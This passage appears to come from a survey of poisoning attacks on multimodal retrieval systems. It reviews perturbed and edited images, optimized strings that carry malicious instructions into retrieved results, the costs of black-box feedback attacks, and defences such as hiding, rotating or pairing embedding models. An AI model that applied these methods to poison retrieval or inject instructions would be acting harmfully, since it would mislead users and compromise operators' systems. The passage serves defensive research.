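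Automatic checks caught few of the edited pictures. In a sample of 180, an image-forgery detector flagged 3.89%, and a combined text check for malicious instructions and factual errors rejected 22.78% of the captions. The same text check blocked every sampled record from PoisonedEye, an earlier attack that depends on written instructions. Comparing captions with their images does little to identify false ones. *Hidden in the Metadata* found that its false captions matched their images about as closely as the true ones did.

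An edited photograph also cannot convey many facts without text. Ju and colleagues counted 801 of their 1,000 queries as concerning matters such as when a building was constructed or who made an artwork. A readable date or name added to the image could supply such a fact, but a text-reading filter could then inspect it.

A generator's own knowledge gives only modest protection against edited pictures. The six generators that Liang and colleagues tested gave the attacker's answer 63.3% of the time on questions that two open models could answer without any evidence, compared with 76.4% on questions that neither model could answer. Displacing evidence has no comparable effect on questions that the generator can answer from memory, because it does not need the missing records. More knowledgeable generators should therefore be harder to harm by crowding out evidence, but false evidence could still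 mislead them.

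## Whether hiding or changing the embedding model protects a system

Perturbed images usually lose their high rank when the embedding model changes, which suggests some simple defences. An operator could keep the model's name secret, replace the model from time to time, or pass an item to the generator only if two different models both rank it highly. Secrecy and replacement work only if the attacker can neither guess the model nor test images on it. That condition has already failed for planted text, where feedback from a paid embedding service was enough to get the text into the top five results for nearly every query. Feedback has worked less well for planted images, and no study appears to have tested replacement or two-model agreement on them.

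### How much an unknown model protects

The low transfer rates reported earlier, zero for document pages and 3% for the photographs of Ju and colleagues, come from a few sets of models. Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, found rates from 0.1% to 76.9% in a single experiment. They perturbed photographs to make each rank first for as many queries as possible, planted them one at a time in a collection of 5,000, and searched with 25,000 captions. In different tests, the attacker had full access to the deployed model, used three other models as surrogates, or had no surrogate but could send images to the deployed model and see the resulting vectors. The table shows the average share of queries for which the planted photograph ranked first.

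| Deployed model | Full access | Three other models as surrogates | Feedback only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 85.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| OpenCLIP, transformer | 84.4% | 76.2% | 0.7% |
| AudioCLIP | 62.0% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| OpenCLIP, convolutional | 97.6% | 0.1% | 5.0% |

As noted earlier, held-out ensemble tests with planted photographs are lacking. This experiment is an exception, although it covers image search without a generator. ImageBind keeps the image encoder of the transformer OpenCLIP, so optimizing on one is almost the same as optimizing on the other. Switching between those two models would have given an operator very little protection.

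However, an attack can fail to transfer even between models with a shared origin. AudioCLIP builds on a convolutional CLIP model, yet the photographs in the table almost never transferred between AudioCLIP and the convolutional OpenCLIP. Those photographs had to outrank the rest of the collection for thousands of captions. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* tested images that only had to match one chosen label, and images optimized on either of these two models fooled the other in 88% to 92% of cases.

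A private variant of a public model gives partial protection. Pinecone, a vector database company, built an image search application on its own version of CLIP. Zhang and colleagues optimized photographs using the public OpenCLIP and planted them in that application. The planted photographs reached the top five for 31.7% of queries, compared with 61.0% when the search used OpenCLIP. The collection held only 200 photographs, but a random one would have reached the top five for about 2.5% of queries.

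Further training can block transfer completely. Images optimized on CLIP models transferred to a partly trained version of AudioCLIP but not to the final version. The additional training also made the model worse at handling images, which is why Zhang and colleagues used the partly trained version for their image tests.

### Guessing the model

Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers can often guess the deployed model, because real systems use a fairly small pool of encoders. Shereen and colleagues report that one version of CLIP was downloaded 7.2 million times in one month of 2025. Some choices are public, such as the retailer Wayfair's use of Google's Vertex AI embeddings. Shereen and colleagues also point to techniques that identify a model from its output. These should be easier to use on a generator, whose answers users see, than on an embedding model whose vectors never leave the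 system.

An attacker who does not know which embedding model a system uses can plant several images, each optimized on a different public model. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of deployed systems use one of five public models. An attacker who plants five images, one optimized on each model, has a suitable image in 70% of systems. Hiding the model therefore protects a system best when the operator uses an unusual one and each person can add only a few items.

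### Feedback from a closed embedding service

Anyone with an account at a closed embedding service can usually send it text or images and receive vectors. An attacker can therefore embed the target query and the planted item, calculate their similarity, and keep only the changes to the item that increase it. This avoids the mismatch between surrogate and deployed model, because the attacker tests each change on the deployed model.

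In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues used this kind of feedback to plant text. They placed a short string of words before a malicious instruction so that the system would retrieve it. Their method samples many candidate strings, keeps those most similar to the query, and samples new strings that resemble them. It uses no gradients, and the attacker does not need to see the collection.

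The team tested eight embedding models, including closed ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba Cloud, on a collection of financial questions. The planted text reached the top five results for 90% of queries with OpenAI's model and 100% with the other seven. These rates are all multiples of ten, which suggests the team ran only ten queries per model. They tested one open model more broadly, with 100 queries in each of 11 collections. Adding strings of five to ten tokens made retrieval nearly perfect in seven collections, and strings of about 15 tokens typically raised it above 80% in the hardest ones. The instruction was never retrieved without the added string.

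Each attack took at most 150,000 calls and cost between $0.21 and $0.76 per query on the closed services. The size of the collection had no visible effect on success, but attacks failed more often when clean documents closely matched the query. In the MS MARCO collection, the fifth-best clean document had a similarity to the query of about 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded.

An attacker still benefits from knowing which embedding service to query, because strings optimized on other models reached the top five under OpenAI's model for only 0% to 30% of queries. But preparing a separate text for each of the eight models would cost at most about $6 per query. Chang and colleagues did not test rerankers or searches that combine vectors with keyword matching, so these might still stop the attack.

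### Why feedback works less well for images

A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, and the attacker can change each one only slightly if the perturbation is to stay inconspicuous. For d values, a small random change moves the score on average by this fraction of what the best change of the same size would achieve:

√(2 / (πd))

Here the fraction is about 0.2%, and half of all random changes lower the score. Attackers improve the odds by changing whole blocks of pixels at once, but still need thousands of calls. An attacker planting text can swap entire words, and a single swap may move the vector far.

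In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the planted photographs ranked first for only 0.7% to 5.0% of queries after up to 100,000 calls per image, and reached the top ten for 15% to 23%. Each photograph had to match every query at once, which is very hard. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* used a similar method to match each image to a single label under ImageBind, and succeeded for 98% of images with an average of about 19,000 calls.

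In the same study, the team attacked Amazon's Titan using 50 photographs, giving each a random target label and trying to make that label the closest one to the photograph's vector. With only Titan's feedback, the attack succeeded for 30% of the photographs. Starting from images already optimized on open models raised the rate to 42%, a difference of only six photographs. Direct transfer from the open models, without feedback, succeeded for 3%, a figure that must come from a different sample because 3% of 50 is 1.5. The calls to Titan cost a little over $1 per photograph.

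Choosing a label is a different task from ranking in a search. For a perturbed image I′ and a target text t, the two conditions are:

label: cos(I′, t) > cos(I′, u) for every other label u

search: cos(I′, t) > cos(D, t) for every clean image D

In the first case, the target text is ranked against other texts, while in the second, the planted image is ranked against other images, some of which may show what the query describes. When the attack combined surrogates and feedback, the perturbed photographs had an average similarity of 0.42 to their target labels under Titan, while genuine photographs averaged 0.47 with their own labels. A typical perturbed photograph would therefore have ranked below a good clean match.

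More calls might have changed that, because the team stopped each attack once the label was wrong. The team also ran the full 100,000 calls on ImageBind, and average similarity rose from 0.26 to 0.37, compared with 0.29 for genuine photographs. So feedback can bring an image closer to a chosen text than a genuine match is, at least on that model.

No published study appears to have planted perturbed images in a collection searched by a current closed service. Newer services include Amazon's Nova embeddings and Google's Gemini Embedding 2, both cited in *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?* (2026). *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) attacks Gemini and Cohere embeddings, but its goal is to recover an image's content from its vector. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) tests Titan with ordinary image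 changes rather than optimized perturbations.

An operator who runs a private model and shows users only search results gives away less, but attackers can still use those results. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (2018) used ranked results from an unknown system to train a local copy as the surrogate. *QAIR* (2021) disrupted Bing Visual Search in 98% of attempts, with an average of 33 queries. Both attacks had the easier goal of making a search return the wrong images.

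### Replacing the model

An operator who replaces the embedding model has to embed the whole collection again, because vectors from different models are not comparable. An image optimized on the old model then loses its high rank unless the attack transfers to the new model. The image stays in the collection, though, and becomes effective again if the operator returns to the old model.

Suppose a system rotates each month among four embedding models that the attacker knows. An image optimized on one model works a quarter of the time, but four images, one for each model, give the attacker a working image every month. Rotating within a small public set therefore increases the number of images needed but does not stop the attack.

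Upgrading to another embedding model in the same family may not protect a system. In tests by Chang and colleagues, text optimized on one Qwen embedding model reached the top five results under another for 80% to 100% of queries. Perturbed images might transfer less well than text between such models, but that comparison is missing.

### Requiring two models to agree

Under an agreement rule, every image has to pass both models, so an attacker can't succeed by planting a separate image for each candidate model. An attacker who knows the two models can optimize one image on both, but that is harder. In the revised ensemble tests described earlier, at most one in five pages aimed at a single query reached the top five under all three models.

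The benefit depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. If each model accepts a share p of some group of items, and ρ is the correlation between their decisions, the share that both accept is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

In an invented example, each model alone accepts 40 of 100 poisoned images and finds the correct evidence for 80 of 100 queries.

| Correlation ρ | Poisoned images that pass both | Queries with correct evidence from both |
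|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 28 | 72 |
| 1 | 40 | 80 |

With independent decisions, the rule blocks 24 of the 40 poisoned images but loses the correct evidence for 16 queries. With perfectly correlated decisions, the rule has no effect. The operator benefits most from two models that agree on clean images and disagree on poisoned ones.

Requiring two embedding models to accept each image probably helps most against perturbed pictures of unrelated subjects. An image must pass both models, so if only 3% transfer to the second, at most 3% get through. The benefit depends on which second model is used, since Shen and colleagues found uneven transfer rates. The check helps least against readable false content. The edited pictures of Liang and colleagues ranked well under three embedding models because they suited the query, so two models would probably accept many of the same ones.

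The closest published test uses text. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) retrieve 50 passages, embed them again with a second model, sort them into three clusters and keep the largest. Used alone, this step lowered the attack's success rate from 67% to 33% for ordinary planted passages, and from about 74% to 57% for passages optimized on the search model's gradients.

The second model may have contributed little to these gains. When the team clustered with the search model itself, the attack succeeded for 33% of queries on one dataset and 53% on another. With a different model, the rates were 32% and 44%. Neither difference was statistically significant, although 100 queries are too few to rule out a real nine-point difference.

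The step also discarded many clean passages. In a test with reworded planted passages, it removed about 17 of the 50 passages per query, including half of the planted ones (about 2.5) and roughly a third of the clean ones.

These results come from planted passages, which are already relevant to the question, so they may understate how well agreement between models would work against perturbed images of unrelated subjects. Bin Munir and colleagues suggest rotating or combining the second models, but they did not test either idea or an attacker who knows the second model.

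A check that relies on the attacked model is not an independent test. When Ha and colleagues used CLIP to flag records whose image and caption did not match, the filter caught none of their poisoned records.

### Which protections researchers have tested on images

Tests with planted images give direct evidence only for the protection from an unfamiliar model. The case for replacing the model or requiring agreement is inferred from transfer rates and from attacks on text.

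| Protection | Test with planted images | Closest other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Secret choice of a public model | Transfer tests, with results from almost no protection to almost complete protection | Planted text transfers well within the Qwen family |
| Private variant of a public model | One image search application | Final version of AudioCLIP, in a labelling task |
| Closed embedding service | None; feedback tested on four open models | Titan, in a labelling task; planted text on three services |
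| Periodic replacement | None | Transfer between fixed models |
| Agreement between two models | None | Clustering of text passages |
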